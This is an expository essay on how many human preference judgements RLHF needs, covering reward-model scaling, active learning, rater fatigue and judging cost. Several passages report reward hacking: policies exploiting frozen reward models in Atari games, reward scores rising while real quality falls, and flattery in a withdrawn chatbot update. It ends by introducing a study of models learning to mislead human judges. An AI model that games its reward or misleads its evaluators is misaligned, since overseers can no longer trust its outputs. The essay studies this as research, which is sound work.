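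New raters seem to need few extra comparisons too. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters in the training groups. But all the raters were hired through the same process, so this doesn't show that the models would predict the general public's choices equally well.

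A more serious gap is that ε measures the error on pairs like those that people compared, while training moves the policy towards other attempts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask directly how much better a policy can become with M comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among the answers the starting model might give, K is how far the policy may drift from that model (the KL divergence of the drift penalty), and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The second term follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nobody knows anything about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N random draws from a bell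 curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

The formula can also be used to calculate the minimum number of comparisons needed for a given gain. If p is one in a hundred, a gain of 3σ needs at least 4,500 comparisons and a gain of 4σ at least 149,000, or 33 times as many. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so judging one polite answer gives no information about the next. Reward models are useful precisely because they generalise between answers, so these numbers are not a forecast for a real chatbot. The prediction worth testing is the shape of the curve relating the gain to the number of comparisons.

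### Published counts

Published counts of judgements range from a few thousand to about a million. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, compared with 5,500 in the 2017 Atari experiments. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released chatbot, describes over a million human comparisons. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists about 20,000 human comparisons for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of web searches. It also lists Open-Hermes-Preferences, a collection of about a million preferences, all from AI models.

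Researchers who study reward models often also use machine-made comparisons, because enough human ones would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a large reward model label 100,000 pairs.

| Year | Work | Material | Human judgements | Machine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues | Clips from one Atari game | Up to 6,800 | Up to 6,800, in separate runs |
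| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | None |
| 2021 | WebGPT | Answers to questions | About 20,000 | None |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | None |
| 2022 | Gao and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | None | 100,000 |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Chatbot replies | Over 1 million | None |
| By 2024 | Open-Hermes-Preferences | Chatbot replies | None | About 1 million |
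| 2026 | Aouad and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | None | Up to 300,000 |

The rows are not quite comparable. Each InstructGPT ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so the InstructGPT total is at least 200,000 pairs and could be several times that. It is also impossible to infer human time from a count such as the 150,000 pairs in the Olmo recipe without knowing who or what did the choosing.

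### What more comparisons buy

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Trained on all the data, the model with 6.7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of a single human rater. If this trend continued, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million would add four or five points.

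Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of what happens when a policy then trains against the reward model. They needed to know the true quality of every answer, which would have taken an enormous number of human ratings. So they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels as they would have on human ones.

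Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The 2,000 threshold is probably specific to this setup, since 700 comparisons were enough for the simulated robots of 2017.

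Aouad and colleagues experimented with newer models. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each trained model, they measured the largest true improvement that could be achieved by using it to select answers. This improvement closely followed the predicted curve, √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth proportional to M (0.571) or √M (0.803) fitted badly.

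Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The data for the smallest model are not enough to tell which fits better, but the difference hardly matters in practice. On the fitted curve, the first doubling, from 600 comparisons to 1,200, brought 13 per cent of the total improvement up to 300,000. A further doubling to 600,000 would add about 9 per cent of that total. Each doubling adds slightly less improvement than the one before, although it requires as many new comparisons as all the previous ones together.

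Some of this improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons, because the researchers always took 300 comparisons from each prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. People also did not judge any of the comparisons, but when the researchers repeated the test with random errors in a third of the labels, the same curve still fitted, though slightly less well.

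### When the score rises and quality falls

*Overoptimization* means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it for reinforcement learning and for a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They expressed the distance that a policy has moved from its start as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The true improvement R followed

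best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In both cases true quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's own score keeps climbing.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n formula gives an improvement of 0.75 at d = 1. The improvement peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, the best of about 22,000, and to zero at d = 4. With reinforcement learning, the improvement peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

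They attribute the two constants to different causes. A reward model's score is partly noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of an apparent improvement is real. This makes α smaller than the reward model's scores would suggest, but such simple noise can't make quality fall. The fall, which β describes, happens mostly because the policy starts producing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

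The summary project shows the beginnings of that problem. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

The same project shows that overoptimization also occurs when people are the judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one of their reward models to different degrees and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This matters because the formulas come from an experiment in which a machine supplied the judgements.

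Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using the language model GPT-4 to judge true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a policy trained with the drift penalty was no better, at a given distance from the start, than one trained without it. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer who sets the penalty's strength is therefore choosing a stopping point. The reward model's score is still rising at the best stopping point, so finding that point takes new human judgements. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed drift K grow with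 the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3 units.

### Why a stock of comparisons wears out

The comparisons in a fixed dataset are between attempts that earlier policies made. As training goes on, the current policy makes fewer attempts like those and more of kinds that nobody has judged, so more of the reward model's scores are guesses.

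Ibarz and colleagues tested this. In their normal procedure, the judge compared 500 pairs of clips at the beginning and 6,300 more while the policy was training, so the reward model kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour. They then took the finished reward model from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy had the benefit of all 6,800 comparisons from the start of training, but it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the policy found loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose steeply while the actual game score collapsed.

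Both policies relied on the same number of comparisons, but the first policy's loopholes showed up in the clips that the judge saw next, so the judge could mark them down. Even then, the score sometimes dipped for a while as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the judge made many errors. But the researchers found lasting exploitation only with frozen feedback. This is good evidence for Atari, where a loophole is easy to see in a 1.7-second clip, but a false claim in a polished answer may survive many rounds of fresh comparisons.

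Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what renewal is worth. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the improvements from the stages add up to

R = d (α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than with a single reward model. Consider the distance at which a single reward model's improvement would have vanished. Renewing the comparisons once, halfway, would leave an improvement there nearly 1.9 times as large as the best that the single model could achieve anywhere. Later renewals add less, because log k grows slowly. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next.

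That assumption looks doubtful, because new comparisons become harder to make as the policy improves. Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, using answers from successively better versions of the model. According to *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose dramatically over those weeks, and clear preferences became rarer. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another on about 80 per cent of the easiest pairs, which compared an ordinary model's summary with a human one, and on about 65 per cent of the hardest, which compared two summaries from the same trained policy. By the same rough calculation as before, a judgement carries 0.49 bits on an easy pair and 0.23 on a hard one, so hard pairs take about twice as many judgements to give the same information.

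Fresh comparisons don't help with mistakes that the judges keep making, such as missing the hidden gripper or rewarding flattery, a danger seen in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with a machine judge leave out such mistakes, because the gold score is right by definition.

### What it costs for short answers

The time that each comparison takes has also grown. A contractor in 2017 needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. The 64,832 comparisons of summaries took "thousands of labeler hours", according to Stiennon and colleagues. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least 110 seconds on average, some 25 times as long as comparing two clips. This was partly because raters had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post.

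At two minutes each and an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 65,000 comparisons cost about $43,000. A million would take 33,000 hours, or about 17 working years, and cost roughly $670,000. If each took five minutes, they would cost about $1.7 million. These figures exclude recruiting, training and checking the raters, and the summary project also took a lot of the researchers' own time. A company that trains large language models can afford this, even if it has to pay part of it again for every new model.

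Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who wrote some of the example answers and ranked the outputs. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For short answers, then, the human time required has not stopped developers from using this method. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would bring only a modest improvement.

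All of these calculations are based on judgements that take a few minutes at most. If judging one pair took an hour, the 65,000 comparisons in the summary project would take more than 30 working years.

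## Choosing questions so that fewer judgements are needed

When judgements take a lot of human time, a developer can try to learn more from each one. Usually, the policy produces two attempts at random and a person compares them. *Active learning* instead selects a pair whose comparison should give the reward model more information.

### Why a random pair often teaches little

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and melons is positive or negative. The sampled answers include "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between these shows at most that the rater prefers shorter answers. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows how people read such remarks. Language models often give the same answer twice in slightly different words, so random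 sampling wastes many questions. Pairs in which people clearly prefer one answer also teach the reward model little, because it already predicts their choice.

To find the useful pairs, a developer has to know where the reward model is unsure, which a single score doesn't show. The developer can instead train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but begin at different random starting points. The models make similar predictions where the comparisons contain enough information to determine the answer, but otherwise their predictions still depend on where each one started.

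Suppose three such models predict the chance that a person will choose the first answer in each of three pairs:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear answer and a muddled one | 90% | 88% | 92% | 90% | 0.002 bits |
| A detailed answer and a short one | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| Two wordings of the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

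The last column shows how much an answer should reveal about which model is right. It is H(average prediction) minus the average of H(each model's prediction), where H is the same function as in the calculation of rater errors. An answer to a question about length should reveal about 165 times as much as an answer to one about clarity. Suppose all three models start out equally probable. If the person picks the detailed answer, the probabilities become 60 per cent for model A, 33 for B and 7 for C. If the person picks the clear answer over the muddled one, each probability stays within a percentage point of one third.

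The average alone would not separate the last two pairs, since it is 50 per cent for both. All three models predict even odds for the choice between two wordings, so asking about it cannot show which model is wrong. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared three selection rules on simulated control tasks. Expected information worked best overall, followed by disagreement between models and then by closeness of the average to 50 per cent.

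Even real disagreement may not be worth resolving. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a developer who only wants to know which answer is better can ignore uncertainty about how much better it is. If the estimated gap between two answers' scores is 3, give or take 2, the whole range lies above zero, so it is already clear which answer is better. If the gap for another pair is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the range is narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better. Under their rule, the developer subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the largest result. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the developer asks about the second pair, which is nearly tied.

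### Google DeepMind's experiments

Resolving a near-tie matters for ranking every answer correctly, but a policy loses little by giving an answer that is only slightly worse than the best. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the 2026 work, describes a related problem. A small language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten reward models helped to pick two answers for comparison. Picking the pair on which the reward models disagreed most worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suspect that this method kept gathering information about answers that earlier comparisons had already shown to be poor.

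The best method was *double Thompson sampling*. The algorithm draws one of the ten reward models at random and takes the answer that this model scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different answer. Both answers in the pair have some chance of being the best. This method needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. The researchers never changed the language model itself. They measured quality by using the trained reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers.

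In the 2026 experiments, the language model learned too. The policy was a version of Google's Gemma with about nine billion parameters, and training went in small rounds:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble predicts the outcome of every possible pairing, and the algorithm asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The 64 choices adjust the reward model and the ensemble.
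4. The updated reward model scores answers, and these scores adjust the policy before the next round begins.

Asghari and colleagues attached 100 pairs of small networks to one shared reward model, because training 100 separate reward models of this size would take far too much compute. The pairs add less than 5 per cent to the model's parameters. Each pair produces one of the ensemble's predictions by combining a trained network with one whose random parameters stay fixed. The fixed networks keep the predictions different where no choices have yet trained them to agree.

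To adjust the policy, the algorithm takes an answer Y, pairs it with another answer Y′, and reinforces Y in proportion to

p(Y over Y′) − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's predicted chance that a person would choose Y. The small positive number ε is the *affirmative nudge*. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With ε at 0.05, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes towards the better answer harder than it pushes away from the worse one.

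The nudge matters because earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The nudge may work because making a bad answer less likely frees up probability without directing it towards anything good. A drift penalty also keeps the policy near a moving average of its recent parameters, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it does so gradually.

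Fewer human judgements are also needed because the reward model scores answers that no rater sees. On each judged prompt, the policy learns from the pair that the rater compared and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It then learns from another 64 prompts that no rater judges.

After fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy's answers beat those of the original model as often as the answers of a policy trained by the standard *offline* method on 200,000 choices, when tested on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. In the offline method, the original model writes every answer that raters compare, and the policy starts learning only after raters have made all their choices. The tenfold saving therefore comes both from asking better questions and from renewing them as the policy improves. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that updated continuously but chose two of the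 16 answers at random. It too did much better than the offline method, so better questions account for only part of the saving.

### The simulated raters and the thousandfold projection

A simulated rater made all of these choices during the experiment, with no people involved. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. The simulator scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and drew a choice at random with those probabilities. It was also used to measure how often the trained policy beat the original. The 2024 experiments relied on a similar simulator.

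Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the policy and so, like people, behaves in more complex ways than the policy can. The simulated choices were also noisy. The 2024 simulator gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62 per cent of the time on average, while pairs of human raters agreed 72 or 73 per cent of the time in the summary and InstructGPT projects. But the simulator's errors followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. A simulated rater doesn't get tired or misread a long answer, and its standards don't change. The result shows that the algorithm can learn one fixed judge's preferences from few questions, which is necessary but easier than learning from people.

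The report's most striking number is a projection. It says that one million choices made with the new method would match a billion made offline. To get this figure, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices,

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for each method, and extended both curves. There were 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as anyone collected.

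The projected saving depends heavily on the ratio between the two methods' values of b. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold at a million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times the offline one. With a ratio of 1.5, a tenfold saving at 20,000 choices would grow to only about 70-fold at a million. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100 per cent. If offline training levelled off below that, no number of offline choices would match the new method, so the saving could not be expressed as a ratio. The tenfold saving was measured with simulated raters, but the thousandfold figure is a guess about performance that nobody has observed.

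### What happens when people answer

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots on comparisons by real people. People often could not tell apart the two clips in the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions differed most. For example, the clips might differ only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. Simulated raters had hidden this problem because their answers are computed from the exact rewards. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions that were too hard and chose more of the pairs at random, which presumably gave up some of the advantage of selecting them.

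A selection rule that favours barely distinguishable pairs over clear ones could make each answer less informative. By the earlier calculation, a rater who errs 10 per cent of the time conveys at most 0.53 bits per answer, but one who errs 40 per cent of the time conveys only 0.03. If the rule raised the error rate that much, each answer could carry about an eighteenth as much information, which would more than cancel a tenfold reduction in the number of judgements.

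Any rule that favours near-ties selects comparisons that are valuable in theory because nobody yet knows which attempt is better, but that also makes them hard for people to judge. The reward models in the ensemble may also disagree about a difference that people don't care about. A rule based on expected information avoids such comparisons only after the models have learned that people are equally likely to prefer either attempt, and learning this also takes judgements.

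Zhou and Biyik ran a more direct test, training reward models on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. Each system started with eight comparisons and could ask for 60 more. They tried five ways of representing the reward model's uncertainty, each with chosen and with random questions.

With simulated labels, choosing questions instead of asking random ones clearly helped three of the five methods. An ordinary ensemble of five networks benefited most, and the difference was large. Choosing didn't help a method that represents uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network. Zhou and Biyik's method learned fastest or nearly so, but it gained too little from chosen questions to distinguish the gain from chance.

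They then used comparisons that other researchers had collected from a crowd of people. On these labels, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's preferences were too varied for reward models designed to learn one person's taste. That is plausible, and it would also be a problem for a chatbot with many users. But all five methods predicted the crowd's choices poorly with both chosen and random questions, so the test is weak evidence of how many judgements choosing questions can save when the reward model fits well. It also covered short control tasks and dozens of questions, rather than thousands of written answers.

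They also found that, on the simulated labels, the reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted choices, yet the policies trained on them performed about equally well. These policies learned from fixed recordings of behaviour, which can reduce the influence of the reward, so the finding may not hold for a policy that gathers new experience during training. Still, a method that needs fewer comparisons to predict people's choices may not need fewer to train a good policy.

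In the 2017 experiment with Atari games and simulated robots, choosing clips on which an ensemble disagreed led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing clips at random. However, Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real-world preference datasets.

Active learning may suit written answers better than clips of robots, because a person can read the difference between "positive" and "Neutral", whereas a small change in a joint is hard to see. It therefore seems likely to save some human judgements for language models. We don't know how much of the tenfold saving would remain with human raters, and a developer planning a budget has little reason to count on all of it.

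### Starting from earlier tasks

A developer can also ask fewer questions by reusing what a reward model has learned from other tasks. Feedback given while teaching a robot to open windows and drawers, for example, should help in teaching it to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks and then adapted it to new ones.

Ordinary training would look for parameters that predict choices well on the ten tasks as they stand. Hejna and Sadigh used an established technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for parameters that become good after a little further training. If ψ stands for the reward model's parameters and Lᵢ for its loss on the comparisons from task i, the technique minimises

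Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)).

The expression in brackets is the set of parameters after one training step of size α on task i. Minimising the loss after that step gives a reward model that adapts quickly, even if it is not the best for any one task before the step. Whenever people answered new questions, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to these starting parameters and adapted it again to all the comparisons for the new task. Continuing to train the model without resetting it worked less well.

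They tested the method on six new tasks for a simulated robot arm. An earlier algorithm, PEBBLE, had needed up to 50,000 artificial comparisons for tasks of this kind. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest number of comparisons for each task, the new method eventually matched training on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few comparisons. Choosing questions by disagreement improved the new method's results on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but made no difference on others, so most of the reduction in comparisons came from the earlier tasks.

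The comparisons in this test came from the tasks' known reward functions, but because fewer were needed, it was practical to ask real people as well. In two robot-arm tasks, people found the questions easier to answer than PEBBLE's, probably because the pre-trained reward model steered the robot towards objects from the start, so its attempts differed in ways people could see. But a pre-trained reward model can also mislead the robot. When the task was to close a door, it rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first, although the robot could have just pushed the door shut with its arm. PEBBLE, whose reward model was not pre-trained, made some progress by slamming the robot into the door.

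The labels for the ten earlier tasks took no human time because a program could compute them. For a fuzzy objective, people would have to provide those labels too. Suppose each earlier task needed as many comparisons as learning a task from scratch, and each new task needed a twentieth as many after pre-training. If the developer had no other use for the ten earlier tasks, pre-training would reduce the total number of comparisons only from the eleventh new task onwards. If the developer needed them anyway, it would save comparisons from the first new task. This favours companies that train one system for many purposes and keep their old comparisons.

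Large language models already share learning in this way. The 200,000 prompts in Asghari and colleagues' experiment covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and science. No prompt appeared twice, so whatever the reward model learned from a choice on one prompt could help only with other prompts. But the algorithm selected answers and not prompts. It asked for one judgement on each prompt that came up, even if the reward model could already predict people's choices for that kind of request. The researchers list selecting prompts among the next steps.

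A proof by Zhao and Jun suggests how much a developer could gain by dividing a budget of judgements unevenly between questions. They consider d unrelated questions. One is a near-tie, with a gap of ε between the two scores, and the rest have a gap of 1. A standard method that reduces uncertainty about every question equally needs on the order of d/ε² judgements to settle them all. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops asking about the easy questions. With 100 questions and a gap of 0.1, the standard method needs 10,000 judgements and their rule needs 200, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. This extreme example was chosen to show the contrast, and it assumes that the near-tie is worth settling.

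### Fewer judgements, but not shorter ones

All of these methods reduce the number of judgements but not the time each one takes. If comparing two answers takes two minutes, going from 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 cuts the work from about 6,700 hours to 670. If each comparison takes an hour, 20,000 of them still require about ten years of full-time work. Selected pairs may also take longer to judge than random ones, since the selection leaves out pairs that a rater could decide quickly.

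Choosing questions as training proceeds also means waiting for answers. At 64 choices a round, 20,000 choices take 313 rounds, and each must finish before the next can begin. If each judgement took an hour, the rounds would take about eight working weeks, even if 64 raters were always available. In the offline method, any number of raters could judge at once.

The methods also don't reduce *participation time*, the time people spend as the other party in an attempt, for instance as a pupil or a customer, and they may increase it. The 2026 algorithm generates 16 answers and shows a rater two of them. When the answers are text, generating the extra ones takes only computing time. If each attempt were a live lesson, 16 pupils would have to sit through lessons to provide two for comparison, eight times as many as with a random pair. Both Google DeepMind papers leave multi-turn conversations to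 future work. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that a reply in a conversation may be valuable for its effect on what follows, which a rater who sees only that reply cannot judge.

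## How long people will go on judging, and how well

Better questions reduce the number of judgements needed, but people still have to make the rest. A person's patience has three separate limits: how many judgements they will give before they stop, how long they will spend on each one, and how far the quality of their judgements drops as they continue. Someone may compare 500 pairs of clips but refuse to read two 40-page reports. Someone paid by the hour may keep submitting judgements long after they have stopped paying attention.

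The drop in quality matters because answers quickly become less informative as the error rate rises. If a rater errs 10 per cent of the time in the morning and 30 per cent in the evening, each morning answer conveys more than four times as much information as an evening one.

People also have different reasons to stop. Paid raters stop when the pay ends or when they find better work, and those paid by the task have a reason to hurry. Experts such as doctors and lawyers have well-paid jobs to go back to. Ordinary users of a product have no obligation to the developer, so they will probably stop as soon as judging gets in the way of what they came to do.

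### Do people tire of judging?

Researchers worried about tiring human judges before reward models existed. In *interactive evolutionary computation*, a program produces a set of designs, such as faces or melodies, a person picks the ones they like, and the program varies and combines those to make the next set. In a 2001 review, Hideyuki Takagi named human fatigue as the field's main remaining problem and put the practical limit at about 10 to 20 rounds. With 20 designs a round, that is at most 400 judgements. Simple versions of the method have no reward model, so the search ends when the person gives up.

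People who can see a policy learning from them may not slow down so soon. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people used a mouse to send rewards and punishments to Sophie, a simulated robot learning to bake a cake. They could train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and they earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well it then baked on its own. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected feedback to fall off as people got used to the task.

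In interviews, people said they gave more feedback after realising that it helped. Many also tried rewarding Sophie about one particular object, but the algorithm treated this like any other reward, and they did it less as the session went on. This suggests that seeing results keeps people going, though one short game can't show for how long. Contractors who compare answers for an unnamed client never see the results of their feedback.

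Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how steady people's standards are. They had 90 online workers judge 100 three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button and then, without knowing it, judge the same 100 again. Half of the workers clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half rated each clip from 0 to 10. The 200 judgments took about half an hour, or nine seconds each.

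Workers who rated clips "good" or "bad" gave the same answer to the same clip only 76 per cent of the time, although the task was very simple for a robot. Between the two halves, the average ratings of 74 of the 90 workers shifted by more than half a point on the ten-point scale or more than five percentage points of "good" answers. Of these workers, 48 became more generous. Fatigue alone would not obviously make people more generous, and the study had no group that rested between the halves, so it can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of practice or changing expectations.

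A system can cope with drifting standards by giving recent feedback more weight. Knox and Stone did this in TAMER because they thought a trainer's standards change during a session. The drawback is that earlier judgements, which also took human time, count for less.

Another response is to get more information from each answer. Workers who gave marks took only 34 seconds longer over the whole session than those who clicked "good" or "bad". They gave exactly the same mark again only 25 per cent of the time, but came within two points of it 78 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter that works out from each person's marks which ones amount to "good" or "bad", and how strongly. Marks trained a robot better than good-or-bad answers did when the filter was used, but less well without it. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation ratings needed a similar correction.

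### Inattention and close calls

Raters may remember little of what they have just judged. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain each choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One person chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

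This result shows that a written explanation is poor proof of careful reading, but not that 91 per cent of the choices were arbitrary. The second page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the text to notice the swap, and in ordinary data collection the platform would already have recorded the original choice. It is more worrying that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The rough calculation that gave a third of a bit per answer in the summary project gives less than a tenth of a bit here.

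Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, while it took 33 per cent to do so in one with 2 billion. A developer might not notice, because reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than one percentage point.

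Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs that were closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Real raters should do less damage, since someone who can't tell two answers apart will still get about half of such pairs right by guessing. But a tired or hurried person is most likely to guess on close pairs.

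Developers can avoid some of these errors by asking questions that are easy to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed up to 10 metres a second is possible, asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two apart. A popular rule for selecting questions, called *volume removal*, tends to produce such questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the best question under this rule shows the same attempt twice, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

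They replaced it with the expected-information rule described earlier, which favours questions that people can answer confidently. They then subtracted a penalty for the person's time and effort, and had the robot stop when no remaining question was expected to reveal more than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, for example, the robot would ask a question expected to reveal 0.35 bits but not one expected to reveal 0.002.

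On four simulated tasks, artificial users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under the new rule and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. Fifteen people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot also answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. They found the new rule's questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. However, volume removal is a weak baseline because of its known flaw. Compared with random questions, the new rule reduced the artificial users' wrong answers only slightly.

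### Longer work takes longer to judge

Even an easy question takes a long time to answer if the person has to read two long documents first. The table shows how the time for 10,000 comparisons grows. The first two rows use the times from the 2017 experiment and the summary project. The third is based on an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where students took about nine minutes to decide whether one program was correct. The last two rows use assumed times of 45 minutes to read a legal memo and check its main citations, and four hours to review a week's work. The hourly rates are also assumed.

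| What people compare | Time per pair | Time for 10,000 pairs | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second clips | 4 seconds | 11 hours | $20 | $220 |
| Summaries | 2 minutes | 330 hours | $20 | $6,700 |
| Short programs | 18 minutes | 3,000 hours | $50 | $150,000 |
| Legal memos | 90 minutes | 15,000 hours | $100 | $1.5 million |
| Week-long projects | 8 hours | 80,000 hours | $100 | $8 million |

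The bottom row amounts to about 40 years of full-time work, though a large AI company could afford it. The estimates also assume that reviewers take as long as the work requires, but a reviewer with a deadline will check part of the work and hope the rest is similar. Dividing a memo into sections makes each judgement shorter, but a person who sees only one section can't tell whether it contradicts another.

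### What happens when judges run out of time

Wen and colleagues tested what training on human approval does when judges can't check everything. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

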